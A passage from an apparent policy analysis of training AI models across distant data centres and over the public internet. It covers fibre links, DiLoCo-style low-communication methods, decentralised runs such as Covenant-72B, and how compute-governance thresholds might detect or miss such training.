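Smaller companies can now buy a similar arrangement. In October 2026 the cloud provider WhiteFiber began selling a cluster that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of dark fibre (Lagonsin, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, 2026). WhiteFiber rents the space from the data center operator QTS and the fibre from the carrier Zayo. The link carries 136 Tbps with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by WEKA, which supplies the storage system. DriveNets, which supplies the network, calls the cluster the first commercial one of its kind (Telecompaper, *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster*).

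### Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training run

In 2025, Epoch AI studied what it would take to train one model on 10 GW of computing power spread across the eastern United States. Its hypothetical design places data centers beside 23 gas power plants, each with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply that much power, but uses them to show that a company could find 10 GW in pieces of this size.

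A rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 196 kW, including cooling and other equipment, so 10 GW supports about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, these GPUs would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run up to that time. Epoch AI assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training text.

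The time available for each exchange depends on how many tokens the chips process per step. Larger batches leave more time between exchanges, but beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the update. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments to a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens, against a maximum of 63 million for DeepSeek-V3. Then

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per step ≈ 1.8 million steps

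100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI allows 5 percent of each training step, about 250 milliseconds, for synchronization. In the worst case, where computing and communication do not overlap, this would lengthen a 100-day run by five days.

The gradient of the model, at two bytes per value, takes up 144 TB, or 1.15 petabits. The sites pass pieces of it around the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries a little less than one full gradient each way:

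1.15 petabits ÷ 6 Pbps ≈ 190 milliseconds

190 milliseconds + 24 milliseconds of latency ≈ 215 milliseconds

The switches add about 28 microseconds of delay per site, which is negligible with 23 sites. The racks can also supply the traffic. The smallest site needs 12 Pbps for its two links, and its roughly 1,530 racks have 28.8 Tbps of network ports each, or 44 Pbps in total.

A 6 Pbps link needs about 120 fibre pairs at 51.2 Tbps each. Epoch AI estimates that burying the cable costs $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre another $6,700, or roughly $290 million for the whole route. Switches for 23 sites add $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, which excludes another $150 billion for racks.

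Epoch AI's cost estimate for the whole network seems to leave out the transceivers. A 6 Pbps link uses 7,500 wavelengths of 800 Gbps, each with a transceiver at both ends, so 23 links would need 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, several times Epoch AI's estimate. Even with them included, the network would cost less than 2 percent of the project.

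The critical batch size is a less certain number. If the useful batch were a quarter as large, a step would last 1.2 seconds and the same exchange would take 18 percent of it. Links at the top of Meta's range would bring that down to 4 percent. The design therefore has a good deal of room, as the time to send a gradient over links of other sizes also suggests:

| Link | Bandwidth | 144 TB gradient (Epoch AI's model) | 1.34 TB gradient (DeepSeek-V3) |
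|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber, 83 km | 136 Tbps | 8.5 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Microsoft's whole backbone, 2025 | 2 Pbps | 0.6 seconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Epoch AI's design | 6 Pbps | 0.19 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Meta, low end of range | 16 Pbps | 0.07 seconds | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Meta, high end of range | 48 Pbps | 0.02 seconds | 0.2 milliseconds |

The Microsoft figure, from Converge Digest, covers the company's whole wide-area network before the latest expansion. The WhiteFiber times assume that 136 Tbps is the capacity in one direction. A modest commercial link would be far too slow for Epoch AI's giant model but easily fast enough for one the size of DeepSeek-V3. On land, a company that can afford the chips can also afford the fibre. Across an ocean, the capacity of existing cables would limit it, since 6 Pbps is 30 times what MAREA carries.

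Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single large campuses and spread out only when they could not get enough power in one place. Using several sites means more network links that can fail, more permits and more hiring. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication. Google and Microsoft have connected sites well before reaching 10 GW, though both also use their networks to shift other AI work to wherever chips are available.

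### Fibre and optics as a point of control

A government could start to restrict such networks by refusing permits to lay cable. Epoch AI expects builders to bury cable along major highways and notes that permits for construction across several states would be complex to arrange. Refusing permits would delay new routes but do little to restrict dark fibre already in the ground, which WhiteFiber leased and Microsoft partly relied on. The 120 fibre pairs in Epoch AI's design would fit in a single standard 288-strand cable. Owners can also raise an old cable's capacity without digging, by replacing the equipment at its ends.

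Controls on the equipment would have to cover suppliers in several countries, including Nokia in Finland, DriveNets in Israel, and Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA in the United States. China has its own suppliers, such as Huawei, whose engineers worked with China Telecom on *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. Telephone and internet carriers buy much the same optics for ordinary traffic.

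An order for 345,000 long-distance transceivers would still stand out, but most training runs need far fewer. Sending DeepSeek-V3's gradient takes about 1 Tbps if a training step lasts 10 seconds. Two of the 64 wavelengths on one pair of fibre strands can carry that, using four transceivers. Purchasing records could therefore reveal preparations for the largest runs, but would miss a smaller run that still exceeds the treaty draft's limit.

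Inspectors with access to a site could easily count the long-distance equipment. Each of Meta's largest switches has up to 432 ports of 800 Gbps, so a 16 Pbps link takes at least 47 of them at each end. However, the optical equipment is shrinking. ZenML's *Scaling Network Infrastructure to Support AI Workload Growth at Hyperscale*, a summary of Meta's work, reports that a 1 Pbps backbone once needed 50 racks of optical equipment and needs 6 with 800 Gbps optics.

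The traffic itself would be less informative. Meta encrypts the links between its regional hubs with MACsec, which protects data between one switch and the next. A tap on the fibre would show roughly how much data passed and when, but not whether it contained gradients. The same links may carry stored data, new versions of a model for reinforcement learning, or customers' requests. Microsoft designed its network for all kinds of AI work, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

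Anyone can already find the large sites from public information, without examining any cables. On a personal website, Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked at Microsoft, used photographs to match Fairwater to a 450 MW project in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and traced the Atlanta site's power to a 230 kV transmission line. Patel and colleagues estimated the megawatt capacity of Google's and Microsoft's campuses from features such as cooling towers. Building a large network can also be conspicuous. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighbouring data centers and dug new fibre trenches to create one cluster of 129,000 H100s.

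A data center's power use indicates how much computing it can do, but not whether it could train a model jointly with another site. A private fibre link of several Tbps between two medium-sized clusters means that they could. A register of such links would let regulators apply a cluster threshold to linked sites together, closing a gap in Executive Order 14110, whose threshold covered only machines in a single data center. A link would not prove that its owner had trained anything across it.

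A reporting duty would be fairly easy to apply to the few companies with the largest networks. Google, Microsoft and Meta have each described their networks in public but mostly leave out exact routes and capacities, which a regulator could require. Smaller operators such as WhiteFiber will add to the number of companies to cover. Carriers could report leases, but a carrier that leases out dark fibre does not operate the equipment at its ends and may not know how much data the customer sends.

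A developer might also split a run among many small sites to hide it. Epoch AI remarks that using more than 1,000 sites would bring little benefit, except perhaps concealment. If 10 GW were split that widely, the training method in Epoch's design would fail, because each site would have about 10 MW and 51 racks, whose network ports could send at most 1.5 Pbps, while its two links would need 12 Pbps. The developer would have to use low-communication training, which Google has tested between distant sites on ordinary links. A run like DeepSeek-V3's would not face this bandwidth limit. Its 2,048 chips would fit into ten sites of about 200, connected by a few wavelengths of leased fibre. Each site would draw well under 1 MW, so neither power use nor fibre would make the sites conspicuous.

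### RAND's proposal to pool European sites

Governments can also promote these links. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that European governments prepare to train frontier models across sites in several countries. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation, in clusters each too small for frontier training, while the United States had roughly 1.4 million.

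Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect distributed training to ease two of Europe's problems, getting power and reaching political agreement. Several smaller sites can apply for power at the same time in different national queues, and utilities are more willing to supply them than one site of several gigawatts. More countries would also share the benefits of hosting, which should make agreement easier. Europe would still be short of chips. Its confirmed and likely plans bring it to around 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, against at least 19.4 million in the United States.

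If governments could pool all of the present stock, 123,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their theoretical speed for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 30 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but only about 60 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Other users already occupy many of those chips, however.

China has a state programme with a similar aim. *More than meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the East Data, West Computing plan, under which eight hubs and ten large groups of data centers will form a national computing network. For Europe, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend faster and more uniform permits, a list of pre-approved sites, and clearer rules on moving training data between member states. They also want the European Commission to assess cross-border fibre and make it easier to connect AI sites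 to the main fibre routes. An inspector would need much the same information about fibre to work out which European sites could train a model together.

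## Training across distant data centers on ordinary links

Low-communication training removes most of the need for the private networks that Google, Microsoft and Meta have built, because the sites exchange updates only occasionally or in small pieces. Several data centers can train one model over links of a few gigabits per second, slower than a good business internet line. This method loses some efficiency, and nobody has yet measured that loss on a frontier-size model.

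### Local steps and pseudo-gradients

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in November 2023. It uses two optimizers, an optimizer being the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same parameters, θ_start.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. These are the local steps.
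3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result has one value per parameter and records how far the site moved. It is called a pseudo-gradient, because the sites treat it as a gradient in the next step.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer applies the average to θ_start. This is the outer update.
5. Every site takes the updated parameters and begins the next round.

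For *M* sites, where site *m* ends its local steps with parameters θₘ:

Δₘ = θ_start − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

θ_new = outer update (θ_start, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer update subtracts this average from the starting value and gives 0.92, the mean of the two sites' values. DiLoCo uses an outer optimizer with momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' movement, so changes that keep pointing the same way build up. In the DiLoCo paper's experiments, this gave much better models than plain averaging.

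A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, however many local steps went into it. The sites therefore send the same amount of data per round whether a round lasts one step or five hundred:

average bandwidth = (parameters × bytes per value) ÷ (*H* × seconds per step)

In conventional training, *H* is 1. DeepSeek-V3, with a 1.34 TB gradient and an assumed 10-second step, then needs about 1.07 Tbps between two sites. The average bandwidth falls to 10.7 Gbps with 100 local steps and to about 2 Gbps with 500.

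*H* cannot grow without limit, because the copies drift apart as they train on different text. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments ran up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of performance.

### From local SGD to Streaming DiLoCo

The idea of letting machines work separately and combining their results now and then dates back to at least 1993, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). Researchers took it up again in the 2010s for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. One version became known as local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic step-by-step training procedure. Work on federated learning in 2019 and 2021 separated the inner optimizer from the outer one.

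DiLoCo applied this scheme to pretraining language models in 2023, in small experiments. The sites combined their results every 100 to 500 steps, and the largest model had 400 million parameters, according to a comment on *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the announcement of a later training run. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 1,700 times as many parameters.

The first version also left chips idle during each exchange, which the formula for average bandwidth doesn't capture. The sites trained without communicating and then sent everything at once. With 100 local steps of 10 seconds each, DeepSeek-V3's chips would train for 17 minutes and then sit idle for 18 while a 10 Gbps line carried the exchange.

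Streaming DiLoCo, which the DeepMind team published in 2025, spreads the exchange over the whole round. It divides the model into fragments that synchronize in turn. The chips keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the combined result a few steps later. A short delay has little effect on the model's quality. The average traffic stays the same, but the peak falls sharply, so a slow link can run continuously instead of sitting empty for most of the round.

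All the sites still had to move in step. If one slowed down or failed, the others waited for it.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed that dependence in April 2026. They divide the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model and its own data. Learners can be in the same building or in different regions. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared version of the model. It runs on ordinary processors because merging the learners' parameters takes far less computing than training.

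In the tests the model has 24 fragments, and each one synchronizes every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. The exchange works as follows:

1. After each step, a learner reports to the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the tests the minimum was one. It then allows a short grace period, so that slightly slower learners can take part.
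3. The syncer collects the fragment from those learners and merges the versions. The weight of each is its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, so a learner that has done more work counts for more.
4. The syncer applies the outer update and sends out the new fragment. Each learner overwrites its own version without pausing.

A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins.

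The team's main aim was reliability, and the low bandwidth use largely carries over from Streaming DiLoCo. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In conventional training, each failure interrupts the whole cluster, but with eight learners it interrupts only an eighth of the chips. A company could therefore adopt this kind of training just to keep a very large cluster running, without trying to hide anything from a regulator.

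### What DeepMind simulated and what it ran

According to DeepMind's announcement of the method, training across eight data centers needs 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, against 198 Gbps for conventional data parallelism (Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Both figures come from simulation, and they differ by a factor of about 236. Sending one of 24 fragments instead of the whole gradient accounts for a factor of 24. Most of the remaining factor of ten probably comes from timing. In conventional training the chips wait during the exchange, so the link has to be fast enough to keep the wait short, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo can take up to two full steps to send a fragment.

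The reliability comparison is simulated too. With 1.2 million chips and one failure per chip per year, eight learners spend 88 percent of their time on useful work. Douillard compares this with 27 percent for conventional training that cannot continue with fewer chips after a failure. A fairer comparison is with conventional systems that can, which Google already has. The figure for those in the full paper is 58 percent. The experiments used thousands of chips and imitated the failures of a larger cluster by dropping part of the work.

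DeepMind compared quality by training versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. They averaged 64.1 percent on a set of text and image benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent with conventional training. The conventional score matches the paper's average for a model of 5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. This is good evidence that the method can produce an equally capable small model, but not evidence that it works over long distances.

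The team ran a separate test with a model of 12 billion parameters. It placed eight learners across the United States, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The links between them provided 2 to 5 Gbps, which Douillard considers achievable with data centers' existing connections. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data center. Conventional training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower.

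This is because the model's gradient, at two bytes per value, is 24 GB and takes 38 to 96 seconds to cross such a link once. One fragment is about 1 GB and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, and a learner can keep computing while sending it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth first. They measured only speed in the 12-billion-parameter run, so the Gemma models' benchmark scores are not results for that run.

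### Core Automation's run between two continents

Core Automation is a new AI company led by Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. In November 2026 the company reported that it had trained a mixture-of-experts model of about 32 billion parameters across two sites roughly 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, connected by a 25 Gbps link.

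Two sites that far apart must be on different continents, and a signal would take about 72 milliseconds to travel between them even in a perfectly straight fibre. Bandwidth is still the tighter limit. At two bytes per value, the gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB, which takes about 20 seconds to send over a 25 Gbps link. A conventional run would have to send it at every step. If the sites instead exchanged a 24th of the model per step, as in DeepMind's tests, each exchange would take less than a second.

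The link is small by industry standards. The MAREA submarine cable could carry 8,000 such connections, and a single 800 Gbps wavelength on a private fibre could carry 32.

Core Automation's run was larger than DeepMind's and spanned a greater distance, but it involved only two sites. Two is the easiest case, because low-communication training becomes less efficient as sites are added.

### The cost of adding sites

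The main evidence on how much extra compute multi-site training needs is a 2025 study of scaling laws for DiLoCo by Zachary Charles and colleagues. Epoch AI interprets its results to mean that training across eight sites instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

Epoch AI extends this, by its own account naively, to 10,000 sites and arrives at a factor of six. The calculation assumes that each doubling of the number of sites costs the same proportion. Eight sites are three doublings, so

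cost of one doubling = 1.5^(1/3) ≈ 1.14

10,000 sites ≈ 13.3 doublings, and 1.14^13.3 ≈ 6

The same rule gives a factor of about 1.14 for two sites, 1.6 for ten, 1.8 for the 23 sites of Epoch AI's 10 GW design, and 2.5 for a hundred. A developer can make up the loss by training longer or using more chips.

DeepMind's experiments suggest one reason for the loss. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the updates from different learners, called pseudo-gradients, point in almost unrelated directions, so much of the movement cancels out when the sites average them. If *M* updates have the same length and lie at right angles, their average is shorter by a factor of √*M*, so with 16 learners it is a quarter as long. The team's remedy is to average the length and the direction separately and then recombine them. On a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average score from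 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image benchmarks. With eight learners the image score was still higher, at 37.6, so the remedy did not remove the loss entirely.

The loss seems to shrink as training gets longer. The same team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on three amounts of text, and the gap closed:

| Training text | Conventional, text score | Eight learners, text score | Conventional, image score | Eight learners, image score |
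|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 260 billion tokens | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that their method does better relative to conventional training as models, batches and token budgets grow, and note that Charles and colleagues observed the same trend. If the trend continues, the largest runs would lose the least by using this method instead of conventional training.

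But these benchmarks are too coarse to settle the matter. Ten times as much text raised the conventionally trained model's text score by 6.7 points, so 1.5 times the compute should add only about one point. The scores for two, four, eight and sixteen learners vary by more than that, in no consistent order. A loss as large as Epoch AI's estimate could therefore go unnoticed in the table, or in the comparison between 64.1 and 64.4 percent. Acker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found that their version of the method fell behind conventional training during pretraining, and further training did not fix this. By contrast, DeepMind's models did about as well as conventional ones after further training, though individual scores differed by several points in both directions.

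Developers can also reduce the traffic by sending each value in fewer bits, but only up to a point. DeepMind found that using 4-bit instead of 16-bit pseudo-gradients raised the error on held-out text by only 0.09 percent. With 2 bits the error rose by 32 percent, and with 1 bit by 83 percent.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

A common rule of thumb for the size of a pretraining run is

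total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of 3 × 10²⁴. For DeepMind's 5-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens it gives 3 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

The gap with open projects is also wide. On 5 November 2026, Marin, an open effort to build language models, finished pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens (Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The model uses 23 billion parameters per token, so the run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 80 times as much as the DeepMind experiment. Core Automation's model has about a seventeenth as many total parameters as Marin's.

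Mixture-of-experts models are a particular uncertainty, and most large models now use this design. Developers have to spread tokens about evenly across the experts during training, but in Decoupled DiLoCo each learner can balance only its own tokens, not those of the whole run. DeepMind still matched conventional training, a result it called potentially surprising. Its largest mixture-of-experts test used 3.8 billion parameters per token, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

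Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center Network*, expects distributed computing to supplement the huge clusters behind today's leading models, not replace them. This seems right for companies that already have fast private fibre. A developer who cannot buy such fibre, or does not want to be seen buying it, has more reason to accept the loss.

### Which links a rule would have to cover

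The table uses the formula for average bandwidth to show what each kind of training would need between two sites, assuming steps of 10 seconds. With eight sites, each site would send 1.75 times as much.

| Model | Exchange at every step | One fragment of 24 per step | One fragment of 24 per step, 4-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters (DeepMind's distributed run) | 19 Gbps | 0.8 Gbps | 0.2 Gbps |
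| 32 billion (Core Automation) | 51 Gbps | 2.1 Gbps | 0.5 Gbps |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.1 Tbps | 45 Gbps | 11 Gbps |
| 72 trillion (Epoch AI's design) | 115 Tbps | 4.8 Tbps | 1.2 Tbps |

A register of private links with several Tbps of capacity would miss every run in the last column except that of Epoch AI's giant model. The 100 Gbps condition in Executive Order 14110 would miss the same runs if regulators applied it between sites. Even the 25 Gbps threshold in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is too high to cover DeepMind's run, which used 2 to 5 Gbps, or Core Automation's, which used a link of exactly 25 Gbps and so did not exceed the threshold.

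Lowering the threshold further would not help much. Companies routinely buy 10 Gbps connections for backups, video and ordinary customer traffic. A rule covering every link above 1 Gbps would include a great many places that do no AI training, and regulators would still have to find out what the traffic was for.

The traffic would also be less distinctive than the bursts of conventional training. To keep peak bandwidth low, DeepMind divided the model into fragments of similar size, so that a learner sends roughly the same amount of data at every step. The resulting steady stream could resemble other long transfers.

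Sites can also join or leave during a run. DeepMind tested adding and removing learners while training a 2-billion-parameter model, to make use of chips that are idle at night. Quadrupling the number of learners for half of the computing work cut the training time by 38 percent without harming the model. An inspector who found two of the sites working together might not be able to tell from their connection how many others had contributed.

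A run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 could be split across ten sites with about 200 H800s each. Each site would have roughly 16 TB of memory, enough to train a full copy of the model. With 4-bit fragments, each site would send about 20 Gbps. By Epoch AI's scaling rule, the split would raise the computing needed by a factor of about 1.6 and the cost from $5.6 million to around $8.7 million, though nobody has shown that the rule holds for a model this large. A link threshold of 25 Gbps would catch none of these connections. The treaty draft would still cover each site because of its number of chips, but inspectors would have to find the chips rather than the links.

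## Training open models over the public internet

DeepMind and Core Automation each coordinated all the sites in their own runs. Other developers train on computers that belong to many contributors and communicate over ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) recommends that policymakers call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates physically distant sites and "decentralised" when a community pools its hardware without a central coordinator. But the large decentralised runs so far have all kept some central component that governments can act on.

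The largest finished run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI published in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for pretraining gives

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total.

### How Covenant-72B's contributors shared updates

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a training run that anyone with the hardware could join without approval. Each contributor, or peer, needed at least eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. At least 70 peers took part at some point. The organisers used updates from at most 20 peers per round and 16.9 on average, or about 135 chips if each peer brought the minimum. The run took about 6,200 rounds of 21 minutes each, which would take three months without interruptions.

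The peers used a form of DiLoCo with 30 local steps per round. Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, shrinks the pseudo-gradient before sending it:

1. The peer divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and keeps only the 64 largest in each.
2. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record the value's position in the block.
3. It stores whatever it did not send and adds 95 percent of this remainder to the next pseudo-gradient. Small changes can therefore build up until they are large enough to send.

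For one block, compared with 32-bit values, this gives

uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Compression shrinks a full pseudo-gradient from 291 GB to about 2 GB. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange after every 20 minutes of training took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing.

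They also say that no peer used more than 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, but those speeds are too slow for this result. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbps takes 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 500 Mbps takes ten minutes. The times roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, or 4 Gbps for downloads and nearly 0.9 Gbps for uploads. Few homes have such a connection, but data centers commonly do. Averaged over a whole round, each peer sent about 13 Mbps and received about 240 Mbps.

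### Checking the work of strangers

An open training run has to handle peers who send useless updates, copy other peers' updates or try to collect payment without training. Covenant AI ran the project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency, and used a checking system called Gauntlet to decide which peers had earned payment.

Gauntlet's validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text, applies one peer's update and measures the error again. It tests only some peers in each round and keeps a running ranking. Each peer has its own assigned text. If an update improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text, the peer receives a negative score, because honest training should help most on the text the peer used. The system rescales updates to a typical size so that no peer can dominate the average. About 24 peers submitted updates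 in an average round, and the validator accepted about 17.

Each peer uploaded its update to storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and downloaded the updates that the validator had selected. This let contributors avoid setting up direct links to each other, but it made the run depend on a commercial service.

### How good the model is

Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on a conventional cluster and released in July 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's model. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent against 84.3 percent. Meta's model scored higher on five of the seven tests in the comparison, but Meta trained it on nearly twice as much text.

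The MMLU lead came from the end of training. Covenant AI finished with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, just over 1 percent of the total, and this raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Developers had also learned much about choosing training data since 2023. The comparison therefore can't show how much the internet connections reduced the model's quality. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for differences in data and training recipes, and they did not train the same 72-billion-parameter model in one data center.

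### Earlier and later runs

Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 with computing power from 30 approved contributors on three continents. The run used up to 112 H100s in 14 servers, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time, and then the servers took one to seven minutes to combine their updates. They spent 83 percent of the time computing when spread across several continents, and 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

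Nous Research, another startup, followed in 2025 with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, and also chose who could take part. Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and it scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research announced a series of smaller experiments to improve its next model.

In all these runs each contributor held the entire model. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that this limits the size of a model to what the smallest contributor can hold in memory. It also limits who can take part, since renting eight B200s cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026. (At that price, Covenant-72B's three months of training come to about $1.8 million.) Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, and the startup Pluralis Research instead use pipeline parallelism, in which a contributor holds only some of the layers and may need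 only one GPU. But the machines then have to pass on intermediate results for every batch, rather than communicating once every 20 minutes.

Pluralis compresses those results about a hundredfold before sending them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in mid-2026 that used this method to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Several machines held each of the model's seven stages, so the software could route work around any that left. The system did 63 percent as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

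Orion-100B, also from mid-2026, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained on far fewer tokens. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages on 48 rented A100s in five American data centers, and trained it at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens per second, the run would have needed nearly four years to match Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens.

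The FLOP figures for the decentralized runs all come from the same rule of thumb. The comparison with Grok 4, the largest known run, uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Who could join | Grok 4's run was larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors | 8,000 times |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | 1,700 times |
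| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B, mid-2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable GPU | 19,000 times |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Nobody, rented machines only | 760,000 times |

### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits the public internet better than pretraining does, because the machines that generate attempts at tasks do not need to synchronize. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Contributors' machines generated attempts at math and programming problems. One trusted cluster, run by Prime Intellect, used the attempts to update the model and sent the new parameters back through relay servers.

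In ordinary, synchronous reinforcement learning, the machines wait for the latest parameters before they generate more attempts. In the asynchronous form, they continue with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. The download then wastes no computing time, as long as it finishes before the old version becomes too outdated to use. At two bytes per value, INTELLECT-2's parameters take up 64 GB, which takes under nine minutes to download at 1 Gbps. Contributors send back only text and a little data for checking. In February 2026 Covenant AI released PULSE, a method that cuts parameter traffic by a factor of more than 100, according to The TAO Daily, a news site for the Bittensor community.

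Prime Intellect also had to check strangers' work. Every 32 tokens, a contributor's software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values. A trusted machine could recompute these values up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated the text, which let it detect anyone who had used a smaller or altered model. Recording the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1 percent. A fixed formula assigned the problems, so contributors could not pick easy ones.

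More than 800 machines took part in training INTELLECT-2, and the contributors used four times as much computing power as the central cluster, according to Epoch AI. Only about a fifth of the computing therefore needed fast links. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues report that the model improved on QwQ-32B, the model they started from, but Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it did worse. They add that the cause could be the decentralized method or a more general flaw in the training. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

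### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs of 2026

Epoch AI analysed the growth of decentralized training in December 2025. The total FLOP of such runs had grown about 600,000 times since 2020, or roughly 20 times a year, against 5 times a year for frontier models. The largest were still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and

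4⁵ ≈ 1,000

so decentralized runs would need about five years to catch up. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half, which is after the end of the decade.

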